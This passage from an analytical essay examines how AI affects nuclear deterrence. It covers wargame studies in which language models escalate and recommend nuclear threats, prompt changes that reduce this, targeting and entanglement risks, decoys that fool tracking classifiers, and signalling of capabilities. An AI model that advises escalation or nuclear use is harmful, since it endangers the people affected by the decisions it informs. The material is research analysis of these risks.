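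League and Dawson propose that escalation depends more on the game's objectives than on any tendency in the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue instead that it comes from the training data, which contains a great deal about coercion and nuclear strategy and comparatively little about how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that their results cannot settle the question.

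The two explanations are compatible, since an order to win could lead a model to draw on the coercive strategies in its training data. Payne's results suggest that the model matters as well as the objective, because GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently under the same rules. League and Dawson's results suggest that the wording of a military staff's request may largely determine the advice it gets. The same software could offer very different options when asked "How do we win this dispute?" and "How should we respond?"

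### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If wording can push a model towards force, different wording should be able to restrain it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by repeating part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They ran the version that starts without a crisis ten times for each change they tried.

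One change was to lower the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word. At a temperature near zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one. The other change was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. The game scored every action, from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attack, and the researchers compared the average scores.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
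|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to balance objectives against risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking the model to think about de-escalation worked best and eliminated nuclear actions. Without that request, each country had taken an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or roughly six in total for all countries across the ten games. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent.

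Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They picked Mistral-7B because it had little safety training, which they expected to make it harder to restrain. But a model that escalates a lot has more room to improve, so the same instructions might reduce escalation less in a model that is already cautious. The instructions might also fail under the pressures in Payne's game, which their experiment did not include.

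Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps if that answer is sensible and dangerous answers are rare. But if the most likely answer is to attack, the model would give that advice more consistently. The benchmark ran every model at a temperature of 1, so a lower setting would probably have reduced some of the disagreement between runs, but not necessarily the number of nuclear threats.

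Less escalation is also not always better. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a state that never resists can invite attack. In Payne's open-ended games, rivals learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took its territory. The game's rules exaggerated the disadvantages of restraint, but the problem is real for deterrence, which needs an adviser that can recommend a firm response as well as a way out. An instruction to consider both would be safer than one that simply favours peace. However, Elbaum and Panter tested a version of this, a request to balance objectives against risk, and it achieved only half the reduction in escalation.

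### From a model's answer to a human decision

Neither Payne's game nor the benchmark measured how a model's advice changes what a person decides. In the game the models made the decisions themselves, and on the benchmark nobody made a decision based on their advice. A tendency to recommend nuclear threats would matter little if commanders rejected the recommendations, and the Israeli experiments on targeting suggest that military users can be quite sceptical of machine advice. A model might have more influence through less dramatic choices, such as leaving options out of a briefing.

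Whether a model's advice leads to more or fewer nuclear threats depends on what people would do without it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10 per cent of crises of a certain kind. A commander who gave that advice some weight would probably make fewer threats if human staff would recommend them in 20 per cent of those crises, and more if staff would recommend them in only 2 per cent. Lamparth's study found that models could be more aggressive than experts, but the models were old and the game had no nuclear options.

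Armed forces also rarely use a model on its own. Their systems add standing instructions, classified documents and links to other software, any of which could change the advice. The advice may also depend on the language used. Jensen and colleagues used only English, but they cite work by Touchent (2026) in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

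A direct test would give officers the same simulated crisis and randomly assign them restrained advice, escalatory advice or none, then compare their decisions. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test shows such an experiment is feasible. The new experiment should use the complete system that officers would have in a real crisis and give some of them only a few minutes to decide.

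## How conventional AI systems affect deterrence

Military AI today mostly supports decisions about conventional forces such as ships, tanks and aircraft, but these decisions can still strengthen or weaken nuclear deterrence. A state that expects to win a conventional war within days is harder to deter, and conventional weapons can destroy the radars, command posts and launchers that a rival needs for nuclear retaliation.

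### Making a quick invasion fail

A government that wants its neighbour's territory may hope to seize it before anyone can respond. China could try this with Taiwan, or Russia with one of the Baltic states. Once the attacker's troops held the ground, the victim's allies would have to fight a much larger war to remove them. Deterrence by denial therefore requires convincing the attacker that the initial seizure would probably fail.

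AI could help Taiwan a good deal, because an invasion fleet is hard to hide. The ships would have to load troops in known ports and cross more than 100 km of open water. Software could compare satellite images of the ports to spot the loading early, then match each ship at sea to a missile launcher within range. In a hypothetical example, China sends 100 landing ships and needs 70 to arrive. Taiwan has 100 anti-ship missiles on trucks and aims each one at a different ship.

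| Situation | Missiles Taiwan fires | Chance each sinks its ship | Ships that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has the software | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| Only Taiwan has it | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Both have it, and China attacks by surprise | 40 | 50% | 80 |
| Both have it, and Taiwan scatters its trucks first | 90 | 50% | 55 |

If only Taiwan has the software, the invasion fails. If China has it too, China can find and destroy most of the trucks while they are still in their bases, but only a few once they have scattered. The outcome then depends on who moves first, which gives both governments a new reason to act early in a crisis.

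The Baltic states have less room for error. Russian troops would have no sea to cross, and forests and towns would give them cover, so AI would help mainly by revealing a build-up in time for NATO to send reinforcements. Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that threats of force become less believable when a rival has less chance to prepare an attack in secret. They also argue that better intelligence would make allies easier to reassure. During the Cold War, the British defence minister Denis Healey estimated that it took only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. If intelligence could provide some of that reassurance, the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons, which might also reassure Russia. Geist and Lohn expect this only if both sides have similar intelligence, because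 otherwise the side with weaker intelligence would feel dangerously exposed.

Cheap robots could also strengthen a defender. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, recommends using AI to field forces in large numbers. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*, an army could store such robots for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. The side that chose quantity over quality might then have the larger force and still spend less. But an attacker can buy cheap robots too, and lessons from the war in Ukraine may not apply elsewhere. Another RAND study, which applied those lessons to possible wars in Eastern Europe and the Indo-Pacific, calls that war "but one data point".

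A defence that relies on software also has a new weak point. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes how AI cuts military decision times from days to minutes, but warns that China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. If the defence of Taiwan depended on a central platform such as Maven, Chinese leaders might expect a quick victory if they thought they could cut it off on the first day. This is one reason to follow Burdette's advice on cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders know the aim and can act without waiting for orders.

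Denial deters only if the attacker expects to fail, so a defence strong enough to defeat an invasion could still fail to prevent one if the attacker's software wrongly predicts success. That software would rely on exercises and simulations, as nuclear warning software does, because no country has attempted a comparable landing against modern weapons. Geist and Lohn worry that a state confident in its forecasts of escalation might take risks it would have avoided if it were less certain.

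### From a radar strike to a nuclear alert

Conventional and nuclear forces often share bases, missiles, sensors and command systems. This overlap, called entanglement, means an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. SIPRI gives the example of Russia's Iskander system, which launches short-range missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads. The United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships.

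An American campaign to defend Taiwan could lead to a Chinese nuclear alert in the following way:

1. Chinese missiles hit American ships. American software traces the missiles' orders to a command post and their targeting data to a radar. It ranks both as urgent targets because destroying them would protect the fleet.
2. The command post also controls nuclear missiles, and the radar also helps warn China of a nuclear attack. Neither role is in the American database.
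3. An officer confirms that both are military targets and approves the strikes, which succeed within the hour.
4. Officers in Beijing lose contact with some of their nuclear forces and part of their warning system at the same time. A conventional campaign could explain this, but so could the start of an attack on China's nuclear weapons.
5. As a precaution, they send other nuclear launchers out of their bases.
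6. American satellites detect the launchers, and analysts report that China may be preparing to use nuclear weapons.

Each side now has real evidence that the other may be preparing a nuclear attack, though neither has decided on one. The officers and analysts did their jobs correctly with the information they had.

Faster targeting makes the error in the second step more likely. Suppose 1 in 200 proposed targets has a nuclear role that the attacker does not know about. A campaign that strikes 100 targets has a 39 per cent chance of hitting at least one. With 1,000 targets, roughly the number US forces struck with Maven's help on the first day of the Iran war, the chance is above 99 per cent. A slower campaign might eventually hit the same sites, but the two governments would have more time between strikes to explain themselves.

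The same software could also prevent some of these mistakes by checking every proposed target against a list of sites with a known or suspected nuclear role and referring any match to a senior commander. That would be more reliable than depending on a tired officer's memory. It would not protect sites whose nuclear role a state had kept secret, so hiding the role of a command post makes an accidental attack on it more likely.

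Cyberattacks are even harder to interpret. In SIPRI's example, a state uses AI in a sophisticated attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear weapons, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The New Republic raises a similar concern about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles before they take off. A victim that finds an intruder in one missile network may not be able to tell how many others the intruder has reached.

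The war in Ukraine provides some evidence about entanglement. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the "aerospace attacks" that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that deep strikes, cyberattacks and satellite intelligence have not yet led to nuclear escalation in that war. It also argues that precise conventional weapons can give leaders a way to respond without using nuclear ones.

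Ukraine's experience counts against any claim that a strike on a nuclear-related site leads quickly to nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. If American missiles had destroyed the same radar, Russian officers would have had to consider the possibility of one.

The danger also depends on how quickly the victim can launch. Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to fire within minutes. China and India typically store warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime, which SIPRI thinks reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. In a crisis, though, moving the warheads to the launchers could alarm an opponent whose satellites detected it.

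### Finding launchers and submarines

A state could also use AI to search for its rival's nuclear weapons. Missile silos cannot move, and accurate warheads have long threatened them, so nuclear powers put some missiles on trucks or submarines. Attempts to find the trucks with AI go back to the 1980s, when an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans against Soviet mobile launchers. Crewed B-2 bombers would have carried out the strikes.

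Finding a mobile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away while a weapon is in flight. At 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within about 7 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the area is less than 6 square kilometres. An algorithm that recognises the launcher instantly cannot shorten the weapon's flight, but it could help guide a missile that can be redirected in flight.

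Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover the area one mobile launcher could reach during a submarine-launched missile's ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if launched from nearby, and even conventional weapons could work if their flight took only a few minutes. To use these weapons, the attacker would have to move forces close to the launchers, which would alarm their owner. The attacker's chances to strike would last only minutes, so its leaders would also feel pressure to act quickly.

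Submarines are harder to find than trucks. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the search area is tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other.

AI might find submarines by combining many faint clues. A program could compare sonar recordings with the small disturbances a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field and with wake patterns in satellite radar images. Underwater drones could follow up the best leads. Winter-Levy doubts that this would make the oceans transparent, because the drones have limited endurance and struggle to communicate secretly over long distances. The country that owns the submarines could also sabotage sensors, jam signals or play recordings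 of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union also had many other nuclear weapons, so tracking its submarines did not make a first strike safe.

### How many launchers survive

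An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has to destroy nearly all of its opponent's launchers. If it destroys each of *N* launchers with probability *p*, then *N* × (1 − *p*) survive on average. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*ᴺ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
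|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each outcome is independent, it has almost no chance of destroying them all. Even if the chance rises to 99 per cent, at least one launcher survives 63 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous.

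The last column shows why small nuclear forces are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 0.90 probability of destroying each launcher is about as likely to eliminate a force of 10 launchers as an attacker with a 0.99 probability is to eliminate a force of 100. SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation. It expects key parts of the forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

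A state can respond by building more launchers. China's new silos add 350 launchers to the roughly 140 others in its land-based force, according to Federation of American Scientists figures reported by the Arms Control Association. SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for the build-up. But silos are easy to find, so they protect China mainly because there are many of them, or if it launches the missiles before an attack lands. Because the build-up also had other causes, it is weak evidence about the effect of AI in particular.

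The assumption of independence is unrealistic because the same cause can save or disable many launchers at once. A tracking program might misread every launcher that uses a new type of camouflage. A cloud bank could hide a whole region, and a spy could warn every crew an hour before the attack. If the attacker's first missile lands early, the remaining crews may scatter or fire. But one successful cyberattack on the command system could stop all the launchers from receiving orders, including those that survived the strike.

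Suppose a tracking system has a 90 per cent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 10 per cent chance of failing completely. An attack that depends on it leaves 10 survivors on average, the same as independent attacks on each launcher with a 90 per cent success rate. But the attack that depends on the tracking system has a 90 per cent chance of leaving no survivors and a 10 per cent chance of leaving all 100, while the independent attacks have only a 0.003 per cent chance of leaving none. An attacker that knew only the average could not tell these two cases apart.

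### When striking first looks better

The earlier first-strike calculation for states A and B can now take the surviving launchers into account. If *q* is the probability, in the eyes of A's leaders, that B is about to attack, *a* is A's loss if B strikes first, and *b* is its loss from B's surviving weapons if A strikes first, then striking first looks better when

*q* > *b* / *a*

Suppose *a* is 100, and *b* averages 80 if A destroys each of B's launchers with probability 0.90. If better tracking raised that probability to 0.99 and lowered the average of *b* to 30, the threshold would fall from 80 to 30 per cent.

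With the all-or-nothing tracking system, A has a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation and a 10 per cent chance of suffering the full loss of 100. The average loss is 10, so the threshold falls to 10 per cent. It falls so far because ten surviving launchers would do almost as much damage as a hundred, so a small chance of complete failure is better for A than the near certainty that a few launchers will survive.

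Few leaders would judge such a gamble by its average outcome alone, since it carries a one-in-ten chance of national destruction. They would also have to trust the 90 per cent figure, which nobody could test without starting a nuclear war. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might reasonably doubt it. If the system's true chance of success were 50 per cent, *b* would be 50 and the threshold would be five times higher.

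Vulnerability alone gives B no good reason to start an all-out nuclear war, provided that A's own weapons are safe. B would suffer a devastating nuclear attack whether it struck first or waited to be struck, so *b* is nearly as large as *a*, and the same condition puts B's threshold close to 100 per cent. This result is less alarming than the claim, which writers often make, that a state with vulnerable weapons must "use it or lose it", a phrase that Geist and Lohn apply to states that fear a disarming strike.

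B still has other dangerous choices. It might use a few nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war before it lost the rest of its arsenal. It might also adopt launch on warning or let field commanders fire without an order from the capital. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists both as possible responses. A Lawfare article similarly predicts that states will adopt high-risk strategies if very advanced AI threatens their ability to retaliate.

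Russia had already taken some of these steps by 2018, according to Geist and Lohn. It had planned to scrap its large silo-based missiles and rely on mobile ones, but then began to develop a new heavy silo missile, the Sarmat. Since the silos would be unlikely to survive an attack without active defences, Geist and Lohn interpret the change as a move towards launching during an attack. Russia also developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now called Poseidon, which would steer itself around American defences. Russian leaders probably intended it for last-resort retaliation, but many Western observers regarded it as a doomsday weapon.

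### Perceived vulnerability and the case for deception

Geist and Lohn wrote their paper after three RAND workshops in 2017 that brought together nuclear specialists and AI researchers. They were mainly concerned that a system for tracking mobile launchers could be destabilising even if it did not work. If Russia believed that American AI could find its launchers, it might prepare to fire early. The United States might also trust its own system and press Russia harder in a crisis. Geist and Lohn thought that a system that nearly worked could be even more dangerous than one that worked.

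At the workshops, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an adversary's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included an expert on programs that generate realistic fake data, raised the main objection. Its members argued that most machine-learning systems are inherently easy to fool, so a state could keep its launchers hidden by deceiving an adversary's systems.

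Edward Geist later developed this objection into a general theory. In 2019 he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested in War on the Rocks that deception could prove to be AI's "killer app". His 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, describes "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception, according to a review by Karadeniz (2025).

AI-controlled decoys could increase the number of warheads needed for a strike on an adversary's launchers. Suppose state B has 100 launchers and 900 inflatable copies, and state A's classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of the real ones. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of the copies as launchers, A has 140 apparent targets. If B uses AI to make the copies move and emit signals like real launchers, and the classifier misclassifies half of them, A has 545. At three warheads per target, A's requirement rises from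 420 warheads to more than 1,600. In both cases, the five real launchers that the classifier misses escape the strike.

Geist's argument goes beyond decoys. Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that Geist gives two reasons why more sensors will not produce a complete picture of a battlefield. Some of the data will be wrong, and an analyst needs a theory of which data to distrust. More data cannot provide that theory, because the new data may be unreliable too.

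The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. With 20 uncertain sightings, each real or false, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion. A clever program does not have to check them all, but in the hardest cases the work still grows faster than anyone can add computers. The answer may then arrive after the launchers have moved, when it is no longer useful.

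Lin largely agrees with Geist but notes two limits to this reasoning. The theory concerns the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than a perfect one. Finding 90 of 100 launchers would be a great success in a conventional campaign but a failure in a disarming nuclear strike, so approximate answers weaken Geist's argument more for conventional war than for nuclear first strikes.

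Lin finds Geist's point about countermeasures especially important. A side hiding its forces knows them better than its opponent does and can test its decoys in private. When radar exposed bombers, air forces learned to fly low, jam signals and drop strips of metal that produced false echoes. But the hiding side would have to know roughly how its opponent was searching, and the opponent might keep a new method secret.

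Other specialists are less confident that mobile missiles and submarines will stay hidden. In Lin's account, the former arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller fears that sensors everywhere, combined with data analysis, will reliably expose them. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, expects AI to make the search faster, cheaper and more effective. But past predictions of this kind have been too optimistic about sensors. In 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff said that American forces would be able to track anything moving on the Earth's surface within the first quarter of the new century. That period has ended, and no public evidence shows that any country has this ability.

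The early and later arguments conflict less than they appear to, because Geist's theory is mainly about whether a disarming strike would succeed, while the 2018 warning was about whether leaders would believe it could. B's decoys might defeat A's tracking system and still fail to deter A if A's leaders still trusted the system. Decoys therefore deter best when the other side knows its tracking is unreliable.

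Deception can also make a crisis harder to manage. If a state cannot tell where its rival's launchers are, it cannot confirm that they are still in their bases. A hundred convincing decoys on the road might look like preparation for war. An attacker could use the same methods to hide an invasion force. Some participants in the 2017 workshops feared that an attacker could also make a real nuclear attack look harmless to the victim's warning software. States would benefit from hiding the exact position of their weapons while leaving their general level of readiness visible, but fake signals could easily obscure both.

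### Whether hiding can keep pace

Recent assessments mostly favour the side that hides, at least for large nuclear forces. Besides SIPRI's judgement, Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick, who examined likely measures and countermeasures at sea and concluded that missile submarines would remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Burdette's RAND report compares hiding with finding and recommends deception as one of the best military uses of AI. ScienceBlog's account of the report describes swarms of autonomous decoys and a fog of war that might thicken. Geist co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his theory.

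The argument that AI could favour the side searching for nuclear forces over the side hiding them depends on much faster scientific progress. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, from June 2026, argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s if one state has a large lead. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes three developments that would reinforce each other: new sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, more precise missiles would destroy them with fewer civilian deaths, and missile defences would stop much of the retaliation.

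Missile defence could make up for imperfect tracking. If ten launchers survived with one warhead each, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of the warheads would let one through on average. Raising the success rate against each launcher from 0.90 to 0.99 would produce the same average. The attacker would still have to build the sensors, missiles and interceptors in large numbers, and its rival could watch much of that construction and respond.

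A navy might respond too late to a new way of detecting its submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI discovered a new detection method in 2032, the navy could not redesign the hulls in time. It could change patrol routes, release decoys or attack the sensors much sooner, though these measures might not work against a method based on physics that nobody had anticipated.

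This possibility deserves more attention than it received at the RAND workshops because AI has advanced quickly since 2018. But it is still a forecast, and the difficulties of searching the ocean and hitting moving targets are well established. Governments are acting before the question is settled. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, partly by deploying more strategic weapons. These plans fit the 2018 warning about perceived vulnerability, but all three states also have other reasons to expand their arsenals.

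Public evidence may never show whether a particular force is safe. A navy that found a reliable way to track missile submarines would have good reason to keep it secret, so the country that owns the submarines might not find out. Even governments therefore have to rely partly on guesses about their rivals' capabilities when they judge whether their own forces would survive an attack.

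## Showing or hiding an AI capability

A navy that can track its rival's submarines gains an advantage in war by keeping the method secret, but the method can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks it. The machine works, but the Soviet government has not yet announced it, so it fails to prevent an attack. Governments can safely show most weapons; a tank, for example, still works after the enemy has seen it. Green and Long call capabilities "clandestine" if they may stop working once an opponent knows about them. Much decision-support software probably belongs in this group.

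### Why software is hard to show

A state can display its missiles in a parade for rivals to count, but it cannot display software this way. Outsiders cannot tell whether a program runs in one command centre or fifty. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, also points out that general-purpose models make it cheap to turn a civilian system to military use, so outsiders struggle to tell what a state intends when it builds one.

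Even an honest demonstration can quickly go out of date, because the software's performance depends on its data and users. A program that found 90 per cent of missile launchers in last year's images might find far fewer after the rival changes its camouflage. In the aircraft test, West Point cadets and young civilians responded quite differently to the same advice, so a rival would need to know about the staff as well as the program to judge the system's performance.

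A demonstration also shows the rival how to defeat the software. Suppose state A sends state B a list showing where 60 of B's 100 mobile launchers were last Tuesday. B would probably be convinced, but it would also learn which 40 launchers A had missed. If most of those had parked under bridges, B would know where to park the rest. A list of only five launchers would give away less, but B might not be convinced, because A could have got five locations from a spy.

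A could announce that it has the software without offering proof. In the film, an American general dismisses the doomsday machine as "an obvious commie trick". B could be just as doubtful of A's claim, given the opacity and secrecy that Lonergan describes.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A state with a working tool and a state that is bluffing can make the same announcement. A costly signal separates them, because a bluffer would find it too expensive or risky to send. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. A government sinks costs when it spends money in advance that it can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally may face angry voters after breaking the promise.

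Suppose an ally's safety is worth 10 to a committed state and 2 to an uncommitted one. If a military exercise costs 5 and would keep the ally safe, only the committed state gains by holding it. Now suppose a state can instead make a public promise and would lose 5 by breaking it. The committed state loses nothing by promising, because it intends to keep its word. The uncommitted state would risk having to choose between losing 5 and fighting a war it does not want. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average with promises that tie their hands, although these create a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that real cases do not always follow this logic.

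In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. Installment costs are costs a state commits to paying over time, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are paid in advance but partly recovered if the state carries out its threat, as when it builds bomb shelters that would reduce its losses in a war. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge a country's threat of war after telling them that its signal had cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the four kinds, only a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a free signal did. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, so the results are only a rough guide to how governments react.

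These theories are mainly about whether a state is willing to fight. A state that wants to deter with AI also has to show that its software works, and a government can spend heavily on a program without knowing that it will fail.

| Signal | Sinks costs? | Ties hands? | Shows that the software works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Yes | Little | No |
| Exercise | Some | Little | Partly, if the rival can watch |
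| Published evaluation | Some | Yes, if it includes a promise of further tests | Partly |
| Combat use | Yes | Little | Yes, for similar conditions |
| Public doctrine | Little | Yes, if someone would punish a breach | No |

Military budgets for AI are large enough to count as sunk costs. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. But a total does not show what the money bought. Maven's move to its own budget line is closer to an installment cost because it implies years of further payments, though Congress could stop them.

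Exercises give rivals more information about an AI capability. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the US Global Information Dominance Exercises, which connect military commands through an AI-assisted network and test how the commands work together in a crisis. These exercises take up staff time and train the people who would use the software. But the host chooses the scenario, and a rival who cannot see the screens may learn little more than which ships moved.

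*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, and investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. But a government testing a military tool can publish the good results and hide the rest. A full account of the tool's failures would be more believable, but a rival could then exploit them.

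Combat is the most convincing demonstration because the enemy is trying to make the software fail. Ukraine used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, and Mishra and colleagues credit this with enabling precise long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Russian commanders could see the damage but could not tell how much of it was due to the software rather than to informants or better missiles. Success against troops around Kherson also would not prove that the software could find nuclear launchers hidden across Siberia.

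Public doctrine constrains a government only if people know what the doctrine requires. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive contains no such rule. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. A rival could therefore be reassured by a promise that the United States never made. A state could commit itself far more firmly by automating nuclear retaliation, but that raises other problems.

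### A worked choice: the missile-finding tool

Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal a clandestine capability. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes do have reason to reveal one. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated, and if the rival may be unable to develop countermeasures.

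Two Cold War examples show why a state may hide a capability that its adversary could counter. The United States kept quiet about its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. A spy ring told the Soviet Union, which developed countermeasures, and the US Navy needed years to recover some of the lost ability. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to hide the programme.

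In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that the Soviet Union was lying about the airliner it had shot down. The ability to intercept these messages was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

Suppose state A has a tool that finds state B's mobile missiles, and A wants to deter B from invading a third country. A should reveal the tool if the gain in deterrence exceeds the military advantage A would lose to countermeasures. In an invented example, a war would do A 1,000 units of harm without the tool and 800 with it. The chance of war over the next ten years is 10 per cent if A hides the tool, and 8 per cent if B knows about it and believes it works.

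| A's choice | Chance of war | Loss if war comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool | 10% | 800 | 80 |
| Reveal it, and B can do little in response | 8% | 850 | 68 |
| Reveal it, and B soon defeats it | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

In the second row, A gains 16 from the lower chance of war (2 per cent of 800) and loses 4 from weaker performance in a war (8 per cent of 50), so revealing the tool leaves it better off by 12. In the third row, B learns to hide its launchers again and knows that it has succeeded, so A loses both the deterrent effect and the military advantage.

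Inflatable launchers are cheap, so the third row may be the more realistic one for this tool. But if A noticed that the decoys were fooling its classifier, it might be able to retrain the classifier on images of them within weeks, much faster than the US Navy could adapt to quieter submarines.

The table also leaves out the risk of nuclear war. B relies on its mobile missiles for retaliation, so news of the tool might frighten its leaders into raising their alert level or adopting launch on warning. If a mistaken nuclear launch would be a loss of 10,000 for A, the gain of 12 disappears if the announcement adds more than about 1 in 800 to the chance of such a launch over the ten years. Revealing a tool might therefore be dangerous even if it would be very useful in a war and B could not defeat it.

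Hiding the tool avoids this danger only if B does not suspect the tool exists. If B already assumes that A can find its missiles, announcing the tool adds little alarm. If B overestimates the tool, A might even calm B by showing its limits, but B would have to believe that A had shown its best version.

Green and Long also consider a middle course, in which a state reveals what a capability can do but misleads its rival about how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. State A could similarly mention where a few of B's launchers are and let B believe that a spy had supplied the locations, though B would then fear A's spies rather than A's software.

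Secrecy can also prevent a government from making this choice well. The United States protects some capabilities in "special access programs", which very few officials are allowed to know about. One American wargamer told Green and Long that such capabilities appear in classified games as "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that the capabilities work without being told what they are. A commander who knows that little about a tool cannot judge what the country would gain or lose by revealing it.

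### Signals of restraint

State A may also want B to believe that it will not use the tool for a first strike. Costly signals can help here too. For example, CSET suggests that a government could invest in AI models whose reasoning is easier to interpret, or commit to verification measures that it would have to keep paying for.

A promise not to use a capability is harder to believe when the capability is very valuable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case in which other countries fear that very advanced AI will let the United States threaten their survival. An aggressive government could promise restraint and break its word once it had the AI, because the damage to its reputation would be small compared with the gain. A sincere promise might not last either, because new leaders may not keep it and power may change the leaders who made it.

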